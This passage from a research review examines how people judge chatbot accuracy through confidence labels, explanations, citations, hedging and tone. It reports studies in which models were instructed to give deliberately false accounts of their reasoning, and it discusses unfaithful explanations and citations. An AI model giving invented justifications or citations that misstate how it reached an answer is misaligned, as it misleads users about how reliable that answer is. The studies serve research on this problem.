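The gap between the "accurate" and "trustworthy" ratings is small, at 0.25 points or about a quarter of a standard deviation. It makes sense, since a user who finds a chatbot usually right may be unable to tell which answers are wrong, or may suspect it of bias. The survey had no question about the reason for the gap, and some of it may come from the wording, since "trustworthy" sounds like higher praise than "accurate".

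Some children judge trustworthiness separately from accuracy. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers built their own chatbots in workshops. Some of the 10- to 13-year-olds deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot does what it was built to do. Students aged 14 to 18 associated trust more with a chatbot being open about its limits and not overconfident. The younger group had only 24 members, so this is better evidence that children can use "trustworthy" this way than that they often do.

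Most adults in the YouGov survey believed they could tell whether an answer was accurate. About 45% were quite or extremely confident that they could, and fewer than 5% were not at all confident. The survey didn't test whether they were right, and Verí's findings on self-rated AI knowledge are a reason to doubt that they were.

### What "85% confident" means to users

A chatbot could help by stating how sure it is, if users understand the statement. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI weekly or daily. The researchers showed them mock-ups of a chatbot that discussed a medicine's side effects and gave its confidence as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence. Most interviewees preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. But the interviewees disagreed about what a percentage measured, and several switched between meanings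 during the interview.

Suppose the son's answer came with the words "85% confident". If he takes this as the chance that the answer is right, he should expect about one in seven such answers to be wrong and phone the doctor before giving the medicine. Accepting a whole series of such answers would be riskier still, because if errors were independent, ten answers at 85% would all be right only about 20% of the time. He can use the percentage this way only if about 85 in every 100 answers with that label are right.

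He might instead think that 85% of the answer is accurate, as some interviewees did. He would then expect mistakes and look for them. Do and colleagues tested displays that scored each word or phrase of an answer on how well it matched a source. Their example was an answer about two of Beyoncé's films with the release years swapped. When they scored whole phrases, one wrong word lowered the score of the entire phrase, whereas word-by-word scoring marked only that word. The share of an answer that seems accurate therefore depends on how one divides it. An answer can also be mostly accurate but wrong on the point that matters most. If the son's answer makes 20 statements and 17 are right, it is 85% accurate even if the dose is one of the three errors.

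Other interviewees thought the percentage was the share of the answer that came from its source. If so, the son would need to check whether the source was reliable and up to date, because a chatbot can accurately copy an outdated guideline.

The riskiest way to interpret a chatbot's confidence is as a sign that it has already checked its answer. One interviewee said that if a chatbot told her it was very confident, she would assume it had verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". If the son made the same assumption, he would give the double dose without phoning anyone.

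Eight interviews are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but they do show that a chatbot can report its confidence correctly and still mislead people about how much checking they need to do. Several interviewees used confidence to decide how much to check, and one said it would tell him "how much research I should put in myself". They found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. High confidence in a wrong answer was much worse, and the same interviewee said he would probably stop using AI if that happened. Many also wanted to see the sources or an explanation of how the chatbot had arrived at the percentage.

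### How the stakes change the standard of proof

How sure a user needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is, and *C* the cost of acting on it if it's wrong, both compared with not acting. Acting is worthwhile on average if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C)

If a ruined dinner is as bad as a good one is pleasant, a recipe is worth following when it is more than 50% likely to work. If an overdose would be 99 times as bad as the right dose would be good, the son needs to be more than 99% sure that the dose is right. So he could be equally confident in both answers and reasonably follow only the recipe.

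Users also care more about knowing when a chatbot is unsure if the stakes are higher. In the YouGov survey, 79% thought this was important for health or medical advice, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes and trip planning, and 42% for role-playing, entertainment or games. One interviewee was happy with a "high confidence" label on simple questions but wanted 100% confidence for a question about his own health.

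One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* was more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have serious consequences, if he couldn't judge the answer from his own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The son's answer meets the first two conditions but not the third.

In Warren and colleagues' later experiment with 5,151 people, participants rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening ones. The higher stakes in medicine may have lowered these ratings. In principle, higher stakes should make users want more certainty before they act on an answer, without changing how likely they think it is to be right, but users may mix the two when they rate accuracy. Participants may also have expected chatbots to be worse at medicine.

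### How often people check

Nearly everyone in the YouGov survey said they sometimes check AI answers. Of the 1,000 respondents, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. To check an answer, they most often looked for more information online, reviewed the sources the chatbot gave or read what other people had said about the topic. They were least likely to compare several chatbots or ask the chatbot how confident it was.

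Besides wanting accurate information for themselves, 52.2% checked before sharing it with others, 39.8% checked to test the AI, and 38.9% checked because the subject was important. Their attitudes were mixed. On a five-point scale, average agreement was 3.41 with "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" and 3.10 with assuming that answers are accurate unless proven otherwise.

The share of people who say they always verify answers varies widely between studies. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 38% of participants said they always verified what they were told, compared with 1.4% in the YouGov survey. A difference that large suggests the result depends heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question.

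*Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines 368,644 user replies from real conversations, each to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer, and in the rest the user continued without doing either. This is consistent with the surveys, because someone who questions one answer in ten can truthfully say that she sometimes checks. The figure could understate checking, because the logs don't include searches made elsewhere, or overstate it, because it excludes answers that got no reply.

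Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, they questioned about 70% of the answers or more. This group included 14.0% of conversations about technical help, compared with 5.2% of those that began with a writing task. One likely reason is that users can tell code is wrong when it doesn't run, but have no such test for a weak paragraph.

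People may also check less when the result looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. When Claude had produced something like a document or an app, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower, and the share in which they questioned its reasoning was 3.1 points lower. The polished look of the output may explain this, but users may also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague outside the conversation, which the researchers couldn't see.

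Few people click on the sources cited in AI answers. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, Google's machine-written summary, led to a click on a source cited in the summary. Participants in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) clicked on references most often when using ChatGPT, but only about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

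*AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. Users went from ChatGPT to an outside website in 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT never went from it to an outside website in those ten months. These figures probably understate how often users check answers, because they don't count someone who opens a new tab and searches there. Users also have nothing to look up in many sessions, such as those spent drafting an email.

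Yazan and colleagues' browser extension could detect searches in new tabs, and it recorded much more checking. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited websites other than AI tools on all six questions, 54 did so on some, and 63 never did. Among the 54, whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference to which answers they checked. Only 33 participants said in their written explanations that they always checked, so people don't necessarily overstate how much they check. But participants may have checked more than they would at home, because they had a search button beside each answer, earned a small bonus for accuracy and knew that the researchers were tracking them.

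## Explanations and sources

Users who don't look anything up still have the support the chatbot gives for its answer. The son, for example, has a reason for the dose and the name of a guideline. Researchers use the word "explanations" for several kinds of support, and these kinds affect users differently.

### Four kinds of explanation

The most familiar kind of explanation gives *reasons for the answer*, such as the chatbot's remark that weak kidneys clear the drug slowly. Chatbots usually give reasons even when nobody asks. Reasons can be true without supporting the answer. The remark about kidneys is a good reason to lower the dose, but it doesn't show that the chatbot's dose is low enough.

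*Displayed reasoning* is a step-by-step account of how to get from the question to the answer. Many current models generate a long working text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), DeepSeek R1's whole trace is available, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries.

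*Cited sources* can be links or just names. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* found that about 32% of the answers it analysed appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The logs may have lost some links that users saw on screen, so the real gap between the two figures is probably smaller. The son's answer also names a guideline without linking to it.

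*Statements of what an answer lacks* point out a specific gap, such as a claim that no document supports or a side of the question that the answer leaves out. The son's chatbot could have said that it had not found the dose in the guideline. This would have been more useful to him than general advice to see a doctor, because he would have known what to ask.

### Convincing and faithful explanations

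People usually call an explanation good if it is clear, relevant and persuasive. Researchers call it *faithful* if it describes how the model actually arrived at its answer. The chatbot may have given the son's dose because that number often appears near the drug's name in its training text, and then added the point about kidneys because it suited the topic. If so, the explanation would be unfaithful even though it was convincing and true.

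Citations can be unfaithful too. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, give the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital and also finds a page that says so. If the model answers from memory and attaches the page afterwards, the citation is correct, because the page supports the claim, but unfaithful, because the claim didn't come from the page. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were unfaithful. Some systems can't produce faithful citations, because they write the answer first and then search for pages that agree with it.

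Whether this matters depends on how the user relies on the citation. If the son opens the guideline and finds the dose there, he has good evidence for it, even if the chatbot got the number elsewhere. But if he trusts the dose because a respected medical society wrote the guideline, he is assuming that the society's expertise went into the answer, which is false when the citation is unfaithful.

Many users believe a chatbot's explanations show how it reached its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT in June 2024. Nine thought its responses described, at least roughly, how it had reached its answers, especially when the responses had numbered steps or sources. A few who knew more about language models firmly disagreed, and one said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that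 look like an explanation". In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), users of Microsoft's Copilot often assumed that a cited page was the most relevant source the answer had drawn on, although some who opened the links found them irrelevant or misleading.

### Reasons, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment on how explanations affect reliance. In August 2024, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They had help from "Theta", an invented chatbot whose responses the researchers had written in advance, half of them right and half wrong. Theta gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of reasons, with three clickable sources, or with both, and each participant saw each format once with a right answer and once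 with a wrong one. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web, and they were not told which answers were right.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rated justification, right answers (1–7) | Rated justification, wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.58 | 2.81 |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.52 | 5.51 |
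| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 4.45 | 3.90 |
| Reasons and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.99 | 5.44 |

Without any support, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong because of how Kim and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Reasons increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, and there was no clear evidence that they helped people tell the two apart. When answers had no sources, adding reasons raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 for wrong ones, but the difference between these increases was not statistically significant. When answers had sources, the increase was larger for wrong answers (8.7 points against 6.5).

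On average, participants rated the reasons given for wrong answers almost exactly as highly as the reasons given for right ones. Reasons also made participants less likely to ask a follow-up question. When the answer was right, they wrote one 28.2% of the time if it came with reasons and 71.4% of the time if it didn't.

Sources alone, by contrast, raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0. Forty-five participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages. But Kim and colleagues had checked that the sources were real and relevant, and the pages were mostly accurate. They warn that bad sources could make a wrong answer look better supported.

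Some of Theta's explanations contradicted its answers. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which is just under half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had contradictions like this, and none of the explanations for right answers did. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation had a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it didn't.

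The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. But the contradictions are a plausible cause, since 19 participants cited contradictory responses as a reason for disagreeing. People still accepted about seven in ten of these answers, although they could have found the mistakes without knowing anything about the subject.

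### Arguments for and against an answer

Palod and colleagues tested more kinds of explanation on 125 high-school graduates. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, so they mostly couldn't check the answers. Each saw DeepSeek R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging which were which.

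The researchers divided participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers with either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
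| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues call the figure in the last column *false trust*. It was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The group with full traces accepted wrong answers about as often as the group with no explanation, but accepted many more right ones. It judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same as the group with arguments for and against. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

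Users accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, which would be valuable when a mistake has serious consequences. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements. The gap between 46.9% and 54.2% is about seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

The study is better evidence that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments but 56.5% of the full traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments after R1 had finished. The traces are at least text that R1 generated while working toward its answer, although Palod and colleagues cite research showing that traces can be unfaithful too.

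Finding a trace helpful was also a poor guide to whether the answer was correct. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

### Reasoning with mistakes in it

An explanation that contains a mistake can help users only if they notice the mistake. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one social situation each, as a picture with a short text. An AI had judged whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and explained its reasoning step by step. Some of the explanations were sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

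Participants then had to say whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They reported one in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the cases with sound reasoning, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. When the reasoning used words like "definitely" and "without doubt", participants reported errors in 40.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording. Ordinary users may well notice fewer errors, since nobody asks them to look for any.

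Missing steps are hard to notice because the reader has no statement to object to. In the son's case, the chatbot's explanation omits the usual dose and how much to reduce it, but still reads smoothly. When Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models, missing steps were the most common fault, affecting roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. Some of these omissions may be harmless, since people also leave out steps that seem obvious.

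Trust in the AI correlated with agreement with its verdict at 0.82. Park and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people judge the outcome and neglect the reasoning. The correlation is partly due to the subject, since people may reasonably prefer a moral adviser who shares their judgement. The same pattern would be more worrying for drug doses, where a user's agreement doesn't make the chatbot right.

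When the reasoning was flawed, participants who reported an error rated their trust at 1.99 out of 7 on average. Those who missed the error rated it at 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning. Noticing an error probably lowered trust, but people who already distrusted the AI may also have been more likely to report one.

An older experiment suggests that people spot bad explanations more easily when they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. The researchers had told the model to give deliberately false accounts of its reasoning for some suggestions. When participants rated responses one at a time, trust did not differ significantly between the types of explanation, and most people trusted all of them. When they compared responses side by side, they ranked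 the false justifications below the ordinary ones.

Even when participants ranked the responses, a false justification ranked higher than a response that merely claimed the assistant had thought carefully. Nobody checked that the ordinary justifications were faithful, so the participants may have been reacting to how well the false ones fitted the headlines. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also long out of date. But the difference between rating and ranking still matters, because people normally see one answer at a time, as the son does.

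### Do citations raise trust?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Depending on their group, they saw answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants were shown citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others were shown random pages from other people's questions. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 1 to 10.

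Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between no citations and five was small (Cohen's *d* of about 0.19), and the difference between one and five was not significant. The analysis treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

Ding and colleagues report that citations increased trust even when they were random. In their statistical model, including citations added 0.39 points to trust, and making them random took away 0.27. That leaves trust 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

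The lower trust in random citations is hard to explain. Participants saw only a number in brackets, such as [1], unless they hovered over it to see the web address. They did this for only about one answer in ten, so they usually couldn't have known whether a citation was relevant. The lower trust may instead reflect differences between the people in the two groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the presence of citations than about their quality.

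Other evidence suggests that people respond to the presence of citations. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a large experiment in which links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, increased trust in AI search results. The Copilot users described earlier trusted links on factual matters regardless of which website they led to.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from visitors to a public website between March and May 2025. Visitors asked whatever they liked, received answers from two unnamed AI models that could search the web, and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers analysed about 12,000 votes with the Bradley–Terry model, adding terms for answer features such as length and number of citations.

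Answers with more citations tended to get more votes (coefficient 0.209). If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more citations would get about 55% of the votes if it led by one unit on the study's standardised scale. Length had a larger coefficient, 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, an AI model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones, so people seemed to reward both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

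These are correlations, so the citations may not have caused the votes. Answers with many irrelevant citations might have been better in ways the researchers didn't measure. "Irrelevant" also covered subtle cases, such as pages on a related topic or claims that went slightly beyond the source, which a voter might miss even after opening the page. The votes also recorded preference rather than trust.

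Voters slightly favored answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media, and slightly disfavored answers that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too old for current events. Preferring sources that fit the question is sensible, but it doesn't show that voters checked what the sources said.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services (2026)* evaluated a government-funded service that answered questions about the European Union before a referendum. Expert reviewers objected to at least one source in over a third of the web-search answers they reviewed, nearly always because the source was untrustworthy or irrelevant. Some of these answers were fluent and on topic, so a reader couldn't have told from the writing that the sources were weak.

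### Who checks citations, and what happens when they do

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. People opened sources for about a quarter of the answers that had them. In the earlier study, where a researcher watched over video, the figure was about 64%. Ding and colleagues counted moving the mouse over a citation as checking it. This takes much less effort than opening a source, but participants did it for only 193 of 1,976 answers.

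When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source chose the right answer more often (37.0% of the time) than those who had sources but didn't open them (24.2%). This difference may partly reflect the kind of people who check sources. Checking was also often not enough, since participants who opened a source stayed with the wrong answer 63% of the time, even though the pages were mostly accurate.

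One participant in the earlier study asked ChatGPT how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they looked at the sources and noticed the mistake. A source helped here because it contained a plain fact the participant could compare with the answer.

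Ding and colleagues found lower trust ratings for answers whose citations participants had checked. They interpret this using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people check because they are already suspicious. But users might also lose trust because of what they find when they check, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

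Kim and colleagues' results suggest both that some people open sources because they are already suspicious and that some lower their ratings because of what they find there. Participants who opened sources rated the justification for right answers 0.25 points lower than those who didn't, and the justification for wrong answers 0.79 points lower. Prior suspicion alone should produce similar gaps, particularly since the wrong answers in this experiment sounded more plausible than the right ones. The larger gap for wrong answers is consistent with some people finding a conflict in the sources and lowering their ratings.

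Checking a bad citation doesn't necessarily reduce trust in a chatbot's next answers. Ding and colleagues compared participants' trust ratings before and after they checked a random citation and found no significant drop. Some participants may have treated the irrelevant page as an isolated mistake, or failed to recognise from the address alone that it was irrelevant.

### Telling users what an answer lacks

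A system can point out the faults in its answers to users. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of answers to the same question and asked which they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents that covered the question well. The other drew on documents that covered only one aspect of the question, or came from the model's memory alone. Participants judged each pair first without explanations and then again with them.

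Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations (28%) and in 165 of 300 with them (55%). In the other 216 comparisons without explanations, they either trusted the worse answer more or had no preference, which the five-point scale allowed. They trusted the worse answer more in at least 69 of these, because they switched from it to the better one in that many after seeing the explanations.

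The explanations made the choice much easier by stating the weaker answer's faults. For some pairs, the label said that the response "has no traceable origin", while the better answer came with a list of supporting passages. For others, the label said that the response focused on just one aspect and named a topic it might have missed. These labels were always true because the researchers had made the weaker answers and knew their faults. Seeing the same question again with a new label may also have suggested to participants that they should change their answer.

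Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result depends heavily on a few people's habits. "Better" also refers to sources and coverage, and an answer from a model's memory can still be correct. The study shows that people use plain information about what supports an answer, but it doesn't measure whether they became better at recognising correct answers.

In their comments, participants valued sources for figures they couldn't verify but often dismissed them for subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. Some preferred the weaker answer because it gave practical advice or specific examples. If the son wants to know what to do tonight, he may likewise prefer a definite dose to a well-sourced answer that only discusses kidney function.

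### Do explanations make trust better founded?

A common argument for explanations is that they help users judge which answers to trust. This works only if explanations for wrong answers differ visibly from explanations for right ones, and if users look for the difference, understand it and act on it.

Explanations for wrong answers often look no different from explanations for right ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction in the explanation was a reliable sign of a wrong answer, but nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had no contradiction. If half of a chatbot's answers are right and its explanations follow the same pattern, an answer with a consistent explanation has a 12 in 21 chance of being right, or about 57%, which is only slightly better than the 50% chance for any answer.

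Users also have to read the explanation, which takes effort. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites research showing that explanations help only when users can verify the answer, and that users verify only when it is easy enough. The drop in follow-up questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a satisfying explanation can also stop users from looking further.

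Explanations are hardest to understand for the people who need them most, those who can't solve the problem themselves. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who saw a one-sided argument for a problem they couldn't solve judged only 51.2% of the answers correctly, which is about chance. Accuracy was somewhat higher with a full trace (58.9%) or with arguments for and against (56.7%), but these figures come from subsets of already small groups.

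Users also do not always act on their doubts. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a tool that breaks a chatbot's answers about scientific papers into separate claims and shows the evidence for each. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the tool (*d* = 0.44), but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. Some were short of time and edited little of what the model had written. A study this small could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

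Reasons could improve users' results by making them accept more answers, without making them better at recognising the wrong ones. If people in Kim and colleagues' experiment had kept agreeing at the same rates with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would have answered about 63% of the questions correctly without support and 72% with reasons. Supporters of explanations could argue that this improvement matters more than how users reach it, but a person who accepted every answer would have got 90% right.

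The case for explanations is much stronger when they expose faults a user can check. Contradictions and accurate sources lowered reliance on wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and Łajewska and Balog's labels changed many verdicts. But somebody has to find the faults first. Łajewska and Balog knew them in advance. Palod and colleagues instead used a model to write arguments for and against each answer, which meant criticising right and wrong answers alike, and the benefit was small and uncertain.

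A chatbot can still make its mistakes easier to find by showing the facts its answer depends on. Suppose it had told the son that the usual dose is 8 mg, that patients with weak kidneys should take half, and that his mother should therefore take 8 mg. He could have seen the mistake without knowing any pharmacology. If it had wrongly given the usual dose as 16 mg, the calculation would have looked right, and he would have needed the guideline to find the error. A link directly to the guideline's dosing table would have let him compare the two numbers without searching the whole document.

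## Confidence, clarity, detail and warmth

A chatbot could recommend the same wrong dose to the son by saying "Give her 8 mg" or "I'm not sure, but 8 mg may be right", in one line or five paragraphs, coolly or with sympathy for his mother. The wording may affect whether he acts on the advice.

*Confidence* means how sure an answer sounds. It is evidence of reliability if the chatbot hedges more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and hedges on 8 of the 80 right answers and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Its unhedged answers are then right 88% of the time (72 of 82) and its hedged answers 44% of the time (8 of 18). If it instead hedged on a quarter of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, both kinds would be right 80% of the time, and the hedges wouldn't help users tell which answers were more reliable.

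*Clarity* is how easily a reader can understand an answer. Clear wording makes claims easier to find and check, but a wrong claim can also be clear. *Detail* is how much specific information an answer contains, such as facts, figures and named sources. People who know little about a subject struggle to supply specifics, but a language model can invent them, so detail is good evidence of reliability only if someone can check it.

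*Warmth* is the friendliness and good will that users read into an answer. In a person, warmth can be a sign of benevolence. A friend who cared about the son's mother, for example, might check the dose twice before replying. A chatbot can write the same sympathetic sentences without checking anything.

### Assertive wording and factual errors

Developers often ask people to give each model answer a single overall score, and some train models on these scores. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) examined what such scores measure. Crowdworkers marked 900 texts, most of them written by language models, for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, irrelevance and refusing a reasonable request. Other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score most, and factual errors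 lowered it much less.

Part of the reason is that a refusal is obvious, while finding a factual error usually means looking something up, which the people who gave overall scores weren't asked to do. The people who marked errors were told to use Wikipedia or Google, but they still agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94). Their mistakes may also have made facts look less important than they were, because an unmarked error can't help explain a low score.

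Hosking and colleagues then gave models hidden instructions about style. One was to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another was to be "cautious, defensive and uncertain". Two more were to use complex or simple language. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors.

| Style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
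|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |

The researchers found errors at 11 times the crowdworkers' rate in assertive answers, about five times their rate in answers with no style instruction, and less than twice their rate in cautious ones. So assertive wording seems to have made mistakes harder to notice. Complex language had little effect on how many errors crowdworkers reported.

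These figures don't show that assertive answers were less accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the gap between 20.3% and 24.6% is a difference of a few answers. They also acknowledge that their ratings were not strictly unbiased.

The instructions also changed the content of the answers. When asked for a sloe gin recipe in the cautious style, one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

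More assertive answers got higher overall scores (*r* = 0.68). But crowdworkers rated assertiveness by answering "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer is naturally more persuasive, so the correlation probably overstates how much people like a confident tone.

If people reward confidence, training models on the ratings people give will make the models sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found some early evidence of this. Meta's Llama 2, which had more intensive training of this kind, sounded more assertive than other models with similar ratings. The models differed in other ways too, so the training may not be the cause. Command 52B earned good ratings with a less assertive tone, so a model doesn't have to sound confident to be rated well.

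### How detail and tone change beliefs

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite the same responses in different tones to separate tone from content. They asked 304 American adults to judge 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. Participants rated each one before and after reading an AI's response, using a slider from 0 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to 100 (certainly true, or complete agreement).

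The less detailed responses contained one key fact and one source, while the more detailed ones contained at least two key facts, two sources and two statistics. Some responses hedged (e.g. "It is not clear"), some were neutral, and some were emphatic (e.g. "Undoubtedly").

More detail moved people about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position and made them more likely to change sides. The effect of tone was less straightforward:

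| Tone | Average movement towards the AI's position (points) | How much participants thought the AI had influenced them (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| Neutral | 15.6 | 63.1 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 61.9 |

People were more likely to change sides after a neutral response than after a hedged one, but emphatic responses had no significant advantage over hedged ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence makes a message less persuasive, but they didn't compare emphatic wording directly with neutral wording. Neutral wording was also the model's usual style, so the emphatic versions may have sounded less natural.

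Participants moved away from the AI's position in 22.7% of cases after a hedged response and 17.6% after a neutral one. One cause was that they mistook which side the AI was on, which happened in about one case in ten.

The AI's factual answers were always right, so following them helped. Participants judged 63.3% of the factual claims correctly before seeing the AI's response and 80.0% afterwards. But their agreement with the AI on matters of opinion also rose, from 50.0% to 65.2%. The experiment can't show whether people would have resisted detailed wrong answers. Kim and colleagues found that people rated the reasons for right and wrong answers almost equally, which suggests that many would not have resisted them.

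### Hedges that fit the answer

The wording of a hedge matters. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedging in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") made people less likely to rely on wrong answers, possibly because "I'm not sure" clearly refers to the chatbot's own answer. If the son read "It is not clear", he might think that doctors disagreed about the dose.

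Hedges help people find mistakes only if they appear mostly on wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared two ways of placing hedges in a task people did with an AI. When hedges appeared only on the AI's wrong statements, people became better at telling those statements from correct ones. They still accepted 74% of the correct statements, compared with 79% without hedges (not a significant difference).

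In the other version, the AI hedged when its own calculations showed that it was uncertain, and 13 of its 42 hedges were on correct statements. People were no better at telling correct statements from errors. Their acceptance of hedged errors fell by 15.8 percentage points and of correct statements by 18.4 points, though neither drop was statistically significant.

A real chatbot could not place hedges as accurately as the researchers did, because it would have to identify its wrong answers, and then it could correct them. But a model's own uncertainty can still be useful. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. For all three models tested, these explanations brought people's confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy and helped them distinguish right answers from wrong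 ones better than the model's ordinary explanations did. The benefit of hedging therefore probably depends on how well a model's uncertainty tracks its mistakes on the task.

### Longer answers

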